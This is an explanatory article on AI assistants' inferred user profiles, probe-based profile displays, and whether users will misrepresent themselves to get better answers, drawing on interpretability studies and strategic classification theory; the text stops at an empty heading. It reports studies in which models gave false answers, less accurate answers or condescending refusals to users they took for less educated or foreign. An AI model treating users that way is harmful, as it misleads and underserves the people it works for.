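# Will users game an assistant once they can see how it classifies them?

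## What an assistant infers about its user and what a display can show

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It can estimate a user's age, gender, education or wealth from a conversation, often when the user has mentioned none of these, and the estimate affects what it recommends and how it explains things.

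Users do not normally see this estimate. Researchers have built prototypes that display it during the conversation, and some people want commercial assistants to do the same. A person who can see how an assistant has classified them can also try to change the classification. Some users will only want to fix a mistake, but others may discover that a false profile gets better answers and present themselves accordingly. Doing so would affect the answers, any later model that a company trains on those conversations, and any safeguard that relies on the estimate, such as an age restriction. Very few experiments have directly tested whether users of assistants behave this way. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other systems that classify people and from mathematical models of how people respond to classification.

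### The user model

An assistant's user model is its internal estimate of who it is talking to, and each entry in it, such as age group or education level, is an inferred attribute. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Without naming a country, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the assistant quotes the rate against the euro. Had the user mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the assistant would have assumed Japan.

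An assistant's guesses about its user are often useful and mostly invisible. In 2023, Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard and a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a smart work event. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports that ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. Portuguese marks gender in many ordinary sentences, so the guess was much easier to notice than it would have been in English.

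An assistant can also profile a user from information outside the conversation. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, includes the user's account e-mail address in the text that the language model receives and keeps memory files that accumulate facts about the user. An assistant may therefore still profile a user who is careful about every word in the chat.

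### How TalkTuner read its users

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers, and each list has 3,072 numbers.

If activations differ systematically between conversations with teenagers and conversations with pensioners, a simple classifier can learn to tell the two apart from the activations alone. A classifier of this sort is a probe. The usual kind is linear. For each possible value $a$ of an attribute it learns a list of weights $w_a$ and a constant $b_a$, and it turns the activations $h$ into a probability:

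$$p_a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_a \cdot h + b_a)}}$$

Researchers keep the probe linear because a more complex classifier might compute the attribute itself. A linear probe can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in a fairly plain form.

Viégas, her collaborator Martin Wattenberg and their lab built TalkTuner, a prototype that applied probes to the user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's open chat model, and described it in 2024. The team needed conversations with users whose attributes it knew, but real ones were scarce, so it had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. It then added the opening of a sentence to each conversation, for example "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at the last token, where the model is about to fill in the blank. The team trained a probe on these activations for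 each attribute and tested the probes on held-back conversations. The probes classified 94 to 98 percent of those conversations correctly.

The system was less accurate with real people. Among the nineteen students who tried it, accuracy averaged 78 percent after six turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Over all turns, it was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women. The first messages of a conversation carry little information, which probably explains part of the shortfall. The gap between men and women is worrying if it is real, but nineteen participants are too few to tell.

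### What the accuracy figures measure

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether a probe's score of 98 percent on age shows that LLaMa2Chat-13B keeps an accurate record of its user's age. Using the released conversations, between 2,900 and 4,500 per attribute, Garg trained a classifier that counts words and short runs of letters and uses no language model. It did about as well as the probes.

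| Attribute | Possible values | Always guessing the commonest value | TalkTuner's probe | Garg's word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | female, male | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| Education | some education, high school, college or more | 33% | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | lower, middle, upper | 33% | 97% | 96% |

The explanation is that language models wrote the conversations. A model told to play an older adult writes like a caricature of one, so the attribute is plain in the wording and anything that processes the text can recover it. Part of the cue is the writing model's own mannerisms. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent. Where word counts alone reach 98 percent, a probe can do at most two points better,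 which leaves little room to show that the language model inferred anything. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out, which seems right.

The case for a user model therefore has to rest on other evidence. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up on several open models, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied probes trained on synthetic conversations, without further training, to comments by real Reddit users who had reported their gender. The probes identified the gender correctly 89.5 percent of the time. Nobody had written those comments to illustrate a gender, so the result answers half of Garg's objection, but not the other half, since a word counter might do well on Reddit too. There is stronger evidence in the fact that the chatbots' answers changed when Chen and colleagues altered the activations along the directions the probes had found.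 Directions that only reflected the user's wording would not explain that change.

Probes trained on explicit cues about the user also transfer badly to ordinary chat. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Probes trained on prompts that opened with an explicit cue scored 0.98 to 0.99 on more prompts of the same kind, but 0.39 to 0.43 on a test set of natural conversations, which mixed real chats with adversarial prompts. (The score is macro-F1, which balances misses against false alarms and averages over the possible values; 1 is perfect.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that test set. A display built with TalkTuner's method could therefore do very well in laboratory tests and still be wrong about much of what people type in practice.

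A display can be wrong in two ways. The language model may have inferred something false about the user, or the probe may have misread the model's inference. Holmov and colleagues measured only the second kind of error. They compared the probe's output with the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, whether or not those answers were true.

Choi and colleagues measured both on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. To find out which gender Llama-3.1-8B assumed, they had it write a Wikipedia-style information box and an obituary for the user, and kept the conversations where the two agreed. They call this shared answer the model's revealed belief. Instead of a linear probe, they used a decoder, a second language model that takes in activations and answers questions about them. The decoder's reading matched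 the revealed belief 73 percent of the time and the participant's actual gender 61 percent of the time. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) also reports that probes on some of the later layers of Gemma and Llama models beat simple baselines on nearly all its sets of real conversations. These activations do carry a signal about real people, but a much weaker one than accuracies of 94 to 98 percent would suggest.

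### Why not just ask?

Asking the assistant directly what it infers about its user would be simpler than decoding its activations, but it works poorly. On the PRISM conversations, Llama-3.1-8B named the right gender 56 percent of the time, not far behind the decoder. The larger Llama-3.1-70B was right 26 percent of the time when it could answer freely and 6 percent with multiple choice, compared with 47 percent for a decoder that read its activations. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking becomes less reliable as models grow more capable.

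A 2025 project on Llama-3.2-3B, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, found a starker gap between the information in a model's activations and its stated answers. Some of the project's probes identified the user's age group with 95 percent accuracy, but when asked in words, the model overwhelmingly answered "child", whoever the user was. It did little better when asked to output a code word for the age group, so reluctance to discuss age is probably not the whole explanation. Pushing the activations towards the correct age group made the stated answers more accurate. The 600 conversations came from TalkTuner's data, so Garg's caution applies to the 95 percent, but the model's poor stated answers are a finding either way.

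Other models rarely answer the kind of question that this one answered wrongly. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated users who never stated their race, gender, age or status but talked about food, hobbies and character traits stereotypically tied to one group. A probe on Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4 percent of those with neutral topics. Yet when the simulated user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2 percent of the time.

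The written reasoning that many newer models produce before they answer also reveals little about what they infer about the user. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the names of well-known AI researchers as users and measured small but consistent changes in behaviour. Only 118 of 14,066 stretches of reasoning mentioned who the user was. An assistant that describes its user on request, or a panel that summarises its reasoning, would be easy to build but would miss most of what the assistant infers about the user.

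### What a display can show

A profile display is any interface that shows users the attributes the assistant has inferred about them. TalkTuner's display sat to the left of the chat and showed the model's current estimate for each attribute and its confidence in that estimate. The estimates changed as the user typed. Weaver writes that "Hi, how are you?" might change the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and that mentioning a transistor radio might change it to older adult.

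The most basic display is read-only. To change an entry, the user has to write differently or volunteer a fact, and then see whether the entry changes. Volunteering the fact does not always work. In experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues, some simulated users stated their gender and then chatted about topics stereotypically associated with another gender. Probes on Llama 3.1 then misclassified the user's gender in up to 38.6 percent of those conversations.

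Pinning avoids this problem. The user sets an entry by hand, and the assistant then acts as if it were true, regardless of what it would infer from the conversation. TalkTuner offered such a control, which pushed the model's activations towards the chosen value.

An operator could also show no profile and announce only a consequence of what the assistant inferred. For example, an assistant might withhold certain answers from anyone it takes for a minor. This is an access rule, meaning a rule that grants or withholds answers or features according to an inferred attribute. A notice such as "not available because you appear to be under 18" reveals one attribute and one consequence of it. The user sees the notice when an answer is withheld, and so has a reason to object.

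All of these show the user's own result but not the rule behind it. The assistant infers an attribute $\hat{a} = f(x)$ from $x$, everything it has to go on, and then gives an answer $y = g(x, \hat{a})$. A read-only display shows this user's current $\hat{a}$. It leaves out $f$, so a user who sees "high school" can't tell whether the assistant inferred it from the spelling, the subject or a remark about homework. It also leaves out $g$, so the user can't tell whether "college" would have led to a better answer, or even a different one. Pinning lets the user sample $g$, one question and one setting at a time. An access notice directly states one part of $g$. A patient user can work out parts of both rules by trial and error, but this is slow and reveals far less than a published rule would.

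Some entries may have no bearing on $g$. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested prompts that ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B could identify the gender of the name with 71.7 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent, but the name had no effect on what the model wrote. A display that listed this attribute would be accurate in a sense, but it would tempt users to change something that doesn't affect the response.

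A display can also have the opposite fault and omit an inference that shapes the answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a method that translates activations into free text. The text suggested that the model assumed the user's first language was Russian. The cause turned out to be faulty training data. A display limited to age, gender, education and status would not have shown this assumption. But the method's descriptions can invent details, even though they tend to get the theme right. That is tolerable for a researcher who has other ways to check, but much less so for a user reading claims about themselves.

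### Gaming, correction and exploration

Take a display with pinning, and a user who switches the gender entry from "female" to "male".

If the user is a man, he has corrected the system's estimate by changing what he shows it. Viégas did the same in the other direction when she mentioned a dress.

Users game an assistant when they change what they show it so that it forms a less accurate estimate of them and treats them better. A woman who presents herself as a man because she expects fuller answers is gaming the assistant. She may be right to expect them, since Neplenbroek and colleagues cite evidence that users whom a model takes for men receive longer and more detailed responses.

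She might also switch to the other profile, ask her question about salaries again, compare the two answers and then switch back. This is what-if exploration, because she wants to know what answer the other profile would get and does not keep using it.

A user can game, correct or explore the assistant's classification without a pin, by signing with a different name, mentioning a job or copying someone else's way of writing. With a read-only display, these are the only ways to do it.

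Correction differs from gaming in that it makes the assistant's reading of the user more accurate. A correction usually brings better treatment too, so whether the user benefits doesn't distinguish the two. In TalkTuner's study, about four in ten readings for women were wrong, so even honest users would have had plenty to change.

The definitions are awkward to apply in some cases. TalkTuner's gender entry had only two values, because the team had dropped a non-binary category after it was confused with sexual orientation in the synthetic conversations. A non-binary user therefore has no accurate setting to choose, and it is unclear how to classify either choice. In another case, a father pins the age entry to "child" so that the assistant will explain fractions in words his daughter can follow. By the letter of the definition he is gaming, since he has made the estimate of the person at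 the keyboard less accurate and got a better answer, yet nobody has lost anything. "Gaming" is best taken as a description of what happens to the estimate, without implying blame.

A switch from "female" to "male" looks the same in the operator's log whether the user is correcting an error or gaming the assistant. To tell which, the operator would need to know the user's gender, and often the only information about that is the estimate the user has just overruled. Exploration is a little easier to spot because the user changes the entry back. But a user who finds a beneficial setting while exploring may leave it in place.

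## What changes the inferred profile and what a different profile brings

A woman who gets an assistant to treat her as a man benefits only if the answer improves enough to justify the effort of producing the false profile. That effort is often small, since one edit to a message can change the assistant's estimate of the user, and displaying the estimate makes it easier to find edits that work. The benefit is much less certain. Researchers who alter a model's activations directly get very different answers, but in real conversations the answers given to different groups of users differ little on average, and the differences do not always favour the expected group.

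### How small an edit changes the estimate

*What gives you away*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.2-3B, measured how much a single edit to a message changes what probes infer about the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. The study started with 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking, money and tech support, and changed one feature at a time, for example by adding an emoji, removing the punctuation or inserting the word "cheapest". This produced 520 pairs of messages, each an original and its edited version.

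The study measured the change in the probe's score, which is the quantity $w_a \cdot h + b_a$ before the logistic function turns it into a probability. An added emoji moved the gender score by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit. No other edit had as large an effect on gender, not even explicit statements about the user. Some edits changed the entry outright:

| Edit | Entry | How often the entry changed |
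|---|---|---|
| One emoji | Gender | 15% of relevant messages, always from male to female |
| One emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% of pairs |
| Luxury wording ("five-star") | Socioeconomic status | 6 of 10 pairs |
| Budget wording ("cheapest") | Socioeconomic status | 1 of 16 pairs |
| All lower case, or no punctuation | Education | 7%, downwards |
| Typos | Education | 8%, downwards with one exception |

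More complex grammar raised the education estimate, while British spelling and written-out contractions had almost no effect on anything. The gap between luxury and budget words suggests that users can make themselves look rich more easily than poor, but it comes from only 26 pairs and could easily shrink in a larger sample.

The author also retrained the probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and reran all 520 pairs. The ranking of effects barely changed (correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original model), though an emoji moved the gender reading less than half as much in two of the three models. This suggests that a cue that works on one assistant would often work on another. However, the probes follow TalkTuner's recipe of training on synthetic conversations, so some of the agreement may come from shared training data rather than the models.

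The gender probe leaned heavily towards male. It gave a neutral question a score of about +2.75, which is a 0.94 probability of male. An average emoji would lower that score to 2.13, or 0.89, so most messages still read as male. "As a dad of three" raised the probability to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Both phrases moved the score by about 2.75, in opposite directions, but the neutral score was already so high that the mum phrase only brought it down to about zero.

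This makes it easier for some women to game the assistant than to correct its profile of them. A woman who wants the assistant to treat her as a man may only have to leave out emojis and similar cues, but she has to overcome its default assumption that she is a man to get an accurate profile.

It is unclear whether the default to "male" comes from the language model or the probe. When a reader suggested the probe, the author replied that its training data was balanced between men and women, and that the model itself answered "male" 78 percent of the time when asked directly after one neutral message. The probe's result was "male" 85 percent of the time, so it may add some bias.

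All of these readings come from single messages, and the evidence on longer conversations is mixed. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) tested newer open models, including Qwen and GPT-OSS, and found that what a user had disclosed stayed readable for five or more turns with little decay. A user might then need to make only one false remark early on. But *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the TalkTuner paper, reports that three participants saw the profile change frequently and lose information they had given at the start. A user of an assistant like that would have to keep up the pretence.

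Voice assistants are probably harder to game. Speech models identify a speaker's gender fairly reliably, according to *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), and disguising a voice is much harder than deleting an emoji. But the models in that study were poor at recognising age, and voice input pushed their responses towards those suited to a child, whatever the speaker's age.

### Learning the cues from a live display

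Few users would guess that an emoji matters more than British spelling, but a live display lets them test this. In TalkTuner, every entry starts as "unknown", and an alert marks answers that have changed. A user can type a message, check the profile, then rephrase the message and see whether the entries change, in effect running the minimal-pair experiment on themselves.

The confidence percentage beside each entry makes this much easier. By the figures above, an average emoji would take a neutral message from 94 to 89 percent male. If the display showed only a label, it would still read "male", and the user would conclude that the emoji had no effect. With the percentage, she sees that it helped and can add another cue. Even people who aren't trying to game the assistant start to pay attention to their wording. One TalkTuner participant said of the display, "It makes me analyze how I was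 speaking."

In *The Atlantic* in May 2025, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described a session with a live dashboard (quoted in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*). He asked for help with a gift for a baby shower. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the dashboard changed his economic status to upper-class, and the model suggested luxury baby products from brands like Gucci and Cartier, or a customised piece of art. He then explained that the baby was his boss's and that he would be taking the subway from the Queens factory where he worked. The dashboard changed to working-class and male, and the model now suggested a baby blanket or a personalised thank-you card.

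After a few messages, a user in Zittrain's position knows that mentioning an expensive address raises the wealth entry, and that some part of the story about the factory lowers it and also affects the gender entry. Someone who wanted upmarket suggestions would mention the neighbourhood and leave out the job.

He would not know whether the wealth entry caused the change in the gifts. Mentioning the "Upper East Side" might prompt expensive suggestions by itself, and a modest present may suit a boss's baby whoever is giving it. The second message also changed several things at once. A more careful user would change one detail and repeat the question, or pin the wealth entry and keep the wording the same. Without pinning the entry, a user can easily learn how to change the display but will find it much harder to tell whether the change is useful.

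A user who builds an elaborate false persona would also get less from each added detail. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had five open models recommend films after conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age. When a conversation hinted at two of these, the recommendations shifted 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the shifts from each alone.

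### What steering the user model does to the answers

TalkTuner's pins rely on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + N v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the last token, $v$ is a direction that a probe has learned for an attribute value such as "college or more", and $N$ sets the strength. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for steering, on the last token of the user's message, because directions from the probes that read the profile steered the model less well. They added the vector at ten of the model's layers, with $N = 8$, for each token until the answer was complete.

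To test whether the steering worked, the team wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style your hair for a formal event. LLaMa2Chat-13B answered each question twice, under opposite settings such as "college or more" and "some schooling". GPT-4 was then asked to match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. Random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right on all the age and education questions, 97 percent of those on socioeconomic status and 93 percent of those on gender.

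The steering clearly changed the answers, but this kind of success rate only shows that GPT-4 could tell them apart. Which answer is better depends on the user and the question. With education set low, the model explained molecular biology by comparing DNA to a special book of instructions and used emojis throughout. It wrote a conventional textbook summary when education was set high, but many graduates would learn more from the first explanation.

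Some of the other differences are harder to excuse. When a user in Los Angeles asked about the best way to get to Hawaii, the unsteered model mentioned both direct and connecting flights. With socioeconomic status set low, it falsely answered that there were no direct flights, and the user had no reason to suspect the error. When asked for three car brands, the model named Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi at the high setting, but at the low setting it named none and gave general advice about budgets and reliability.

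A participant in the user study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he moved the status entry towards "low", the model cut the trip to eight days. Three participants got longer, more detailed answers after setting gender to male. Gaming looks most worthwhile in these cases, because the user loses information or gets less than they asked for, and can restore what is missing with one click.

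A wealthier profile can also bring unwanted recommendations. As the team increased $N$ in the direction of high status, the model recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments. Someone who pins "upper" to hear about direct flights may have to sift through luxury hotels.

Pinning may also have much stronger effects than a user can achieve by rewording. A pin sets the estimate to complete confidence, and the experiments used a strength chosen because it visibly changed answers. The directions came from TalkTuner's synthetic conversations, so steering along them may produce caricatured answers. A user who drops a few hints about money would probably get a weaker version of the same change, or possibly none.

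Yan and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary use, since the model had only hints in the conversation to go on. The hints shifted the film recommendations significantly in four to seven of the nine conditions, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children affected all five models, while cues associated with White users affected none. Larger changes in activations tended to accompany larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations as high as 0.87.

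This does not prove that the models inferred the user's race or age and acted on it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who mentions Kwanzaa has also introduced a topic, which may explain the films. Either way, a user who wants different films can ask for them, so users have little reason to game an assistant over matters of taste.

### Accuracy and refusals by apparent identity

False or withheld information is a stronger motive. In 2024, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions and compared the results with those for the same questions alone. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and that year's Claude Opus. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, all three were less accurate for less educated users. In one further test, the biographies had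 the same hobbies and very similar language and varied only the education level and the country. These are the percentages of science exam questions each model answered correctly:

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
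| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

A less educated Iranian using Claude Opus would have gained 25 percentage points by falsely claiming a degree. With GPT-4, the same claim would have brought no measurable gain. With Llama 3, an American would have done better by claiming less education, and best by saying nothing.

None of the three models did better on these questions with an educated biography than with no biography. The benefit of claiming a false degree was therefore almost entirely that it avoided a penalty, and a user could avoid the same penalty by leaving the biography out, which is easier and isn't a lie. But users can't always leave everything out, because imperfect English shows in every sentence they write.

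Claude Opus also refused questions about three times as often for less educated foreign users as when it was given no biography. Some refusals were openly condescending. In one, it declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that language models wrote most of the biographies and tend to exaggerate the traits of the people they describe, which may have inflated the effect.

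*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with simulated users who introduced themselves before making a sensitive request. Here too, the refusal rate varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity, and even with the American football team they supported. The model was also more likely to refuse to argue for a political position if the user had expressed the opposite politics. For some kinds of request, though, two sets of introductions written for the same identity produced different refusal rates, so the details of a persona can matter as much as the group it is meant to represent.

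These models are at least two generations old, and people don't usually begin a conversation with a biography of themselves. Both experiments are better evidence that such penalties can occur than that they occur in today's assistants.

### How large the differences are in real conversations

A more recent paper, *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), used conversations with real people. It added a new question to the end of each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B still answered differently for different groups. In some subject areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between women and men, or between Black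 and White users.

The incentive to pose as someone else may be weaker than these results suggest, because a statistically significant difference can be very small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. The team also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to change the answer.

Llama 3 was more likely to tell men than women that they qualified for government benefits, but it recommended higher salaries to women and gave them more favourable legal information. A woman who posed as a man would, on average, have gained on benefits questions and lost on salary and legal ones. Switching to another assistant could reverse the result, since on legal questions the groups that Llama 3 favoured tended to be those that Qwen3 disfavoured (a correlation of −0.52).

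Users who falsely claim to belong to a group may not get the treatment that real members receive, because a model can respond differently to a stated attribute than to one conveyed by how someone writes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of conveying the same attribute to a model. On questions about government benefits, the average result for users aged 18 to 34 differed from that for users over 55 by 0.039 when the user's message stated the age. The gap was 0.002 when the age was in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model). When the age was conveyed only through a conversation written by a real person, the gap was 0.01 in the opposite direction, which was too small to be significant.

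*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* repeated Kearney and colleagues' test with newer models, including Qwen3.6 27B, and a second set of conversations. When recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the yes-or-no questions, at most 2.5 answers in 50 differed. Yet the recommended salary could vary by as much as $20,000 between conversations.

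Much of that variation came from what the conversation had been about. Earlier talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it. Some of the links make no obvious sense. For example, users who had discussed their pets were more likely to be sent to a doctor. With Gemma 3 12B, the recommended salaries for two users who had discussed the same topic differed by about $1,500 on average. If the users had discussed different topics, the gap grew by roughly $180, and if they belonged to different demographic groups, it grew by between $3 and $14.

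The largest commercial models may be more even-handed on such questions than the open models in these experiments, since their developers have put more work into preventing obvious discrimination. But they may still tailor book or holiday recommendations to a user's apparent gender or wealth, where treating users differently looks like personalisation.

On this evidence, a user who wants an open model to recommend a higher salary would do better to chat about five-star hotels first than to change the gender entry. A display would probably mislead her about the reason. She would see the wealth entry and the recommended salary both rise and conclude that the model recommends higher salaries to users it classifies as rich, though the topic alone might have produced the same figure.

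## When misrepresenting oneself pays

Strategic classification is the study of how people change what they show a system that classifies them, and when doing so benefits them. Computer scientists developed the theory for school admissions, loans and spam filters, where people want a particular classification and the institution wants the correct one. Some uses of an assistant's user model are similar, but in many others the user also wants the assistant to be right about them, and the theory then has quite different implications.

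### A published rule and the response to it

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school selected students on that basis, parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books would soon predict little about the student.

In the theory, the system moves first and publishes a rule $f$, which gives 1 (accept) or 0 (refuse) for any set of features. A person with features $x$ sees the rule and presents the features $x'$ that leave them best off:

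$$x' = \arg\max_{z}\,\bigl[f(z) - c(x,z)\bigr]$$

Here $c(x,z)$ is the manipulation cost, in units that make acceptance worth 1. People the rule already accepts change nothing. Everyone else makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, provided that cost is below 1. The system uses the rule that will make the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) points out that real people are less calculating, but the theory still shows when people have an incentive to misrepresent themselves.

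Suppose a medical assistant gives full dosing tables only to users it classifies as clinicians. It scores each user's writing for clinical knowledge, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The users who naturally score above 0.5 are clinicians. Access is worth 1 to every user, and raising a score by a full point would take effort equivalent to 5, mostly time spent looking up jargon, so nobody will raise theirs by more than 0.2.

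If the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, laypeople who score between 0.3 and 0.5 add some jargon and pass it. These laypeople make up 20 percent of all users.

A threshold of 0.7 keeps laypeople out. A layperson at 0.49 would need to raise their score by 0.21, which costs 1.05, so they give up. A clinician at 0.55 needs to add only 0.15, which costs 0.75, so they do it and pass. The assistant now classifies everyone correctly, but every clinician between 0.5 and 0.7 has to inflate their score, at an average cost of 0.5.

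At this threshold, only people who deserve access inflate their scores. The extra jargon leads the assistant to the right conclusion about them, so they are not gaming it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) makes the general point that manipulation adds errors only when the person is truly unqualified.

The example is simple because there is one score and a known cost of raising it. Hardt and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples whenever the cost is "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method exists. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. With simulated gaming, it beat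 a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong.

The effort needed to misrepresent oneself is much harder to estimate for chat messages. An operator who doesn't know how much a single emoji can change a user's profile could badly misjudge how far users can shift their profiles.

### The burden on honest users

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a strict rule costs the people it ought to accept. Their "social burden" is the minimum cost of acceptance, averaged over everyone who truly qualifies, including those who pay nothing. For a threshold $t$ of 0.5 or more in the medical example, it is

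$$B(t) = 5\,(t-0.5)^2$$

This gives a burden of 0.2 at a threshold of 0.7, but only 0.05 at 0.6, where the assistant wrongly admits 10 percent of users. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore halves wrongful admissions while imposing only a quarter of the burden of a 0.7 threshold.

Under fairly mild assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, Milli and colleagues proved that any rule more accurate than the naive one also places a greater burden on qualified people. They argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one. In one of their examples, an aid agency responding to a disaster can't afford to help everyone who games its criteria, but the people in real need may find it very hard to change how they appear.

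The burden also depends on how much effort it takes to manipulate a score. If raising a score takes effort $k$ per unit, people can move by $1/k$, so the operator needs a threshold of $0.5 + 1/k$ to avoid all mistakes. The burden at that threshold is $1/k$. Halving $k$ from 5 to 2.5 raises the threshold to 0.9 and doubles the burden to 0.4.

This matters for profile displays because a live display makes manipulation easier by showing users which edits work. If the operator responds with a stricter threshold, honest users may have to do more work to get the same access. The threshold also can't go above a perfect score of 1. Below a cost of 2 per unit, some laypeople can reach that score, so no threshold separates them from clinicians. At a cost of 1.25, everyone who starts above 0.2 can reach it, and even a threshold of 1 wrongly admits 30 percent of users.

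### When some people find it harder to adapt

Now suppose that half of the users write in a second language and pay 10 per unit of score, so they can raise their scores by at most 0.1. The percentages below are shares of each group.

| Threshold | Errors among users who pay 5 per unit | Errors among users who pay 10 per unit | Burden on clinicians who pay 5 | Burden on clinicians who pay 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
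| 0.5 | 20% wrongly admitted | 10% wrongly admitted | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% wrongly admitted | none | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | none | 10% wrongly refused | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.7 works perfectly for one group but excludes clinicians in the other who score between 0.5 and 0.6. They are as qualified as their colleagues, but reaching the threshold would take more effort than access is worth to them.

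*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. When raising a score is harder for one group and everyone faces the same rule, any rule worth considering errs only by refusing qualified people from that group and admitting unqualified people from the other. In the example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 produces the same total number of errors, because raising the threshold adds one wrongful refusal for each wrongful admission it prevents. If each further step up the scale were harder than the last, as seems likely for writing in a second language, the strict threshold would produce the fewest errors.

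Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the institution. The medical example is one such case. If the threshold starts at 0.6 and the operator gives second-language writers a phrasebook that cuts the effort of raising their scores by a third, laypeople in that group can raise their scores by up to 0.15 instead of 0.1. The operator then raises the threshold to 0.65 to keep them out. A second-language clinician at 0.55 used to need an effort of 0.50 to reach the threshold, and now needs 0.67 even with the phrasebook. In the other group, clinicians below 0.65 also need more effort, and some laypeople lose access. Only the operator benefits, because it makes fewer mistakes.

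A strict threshold can hurt a group even when raising a score takes everyone the same effort, if the group's qualified members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in a job application. Errors may reveal carelessness in a native speaker, but careful applicants writing in a second language make them too. Their main evidence comes from 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so each rise in the lending threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

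An assistant that infers education or expertise from writing could easily underestimate people who write in a second language, since typos lower the education estimate and these writers can't simply decide to stop making mistakes.

### Predictions made for the user

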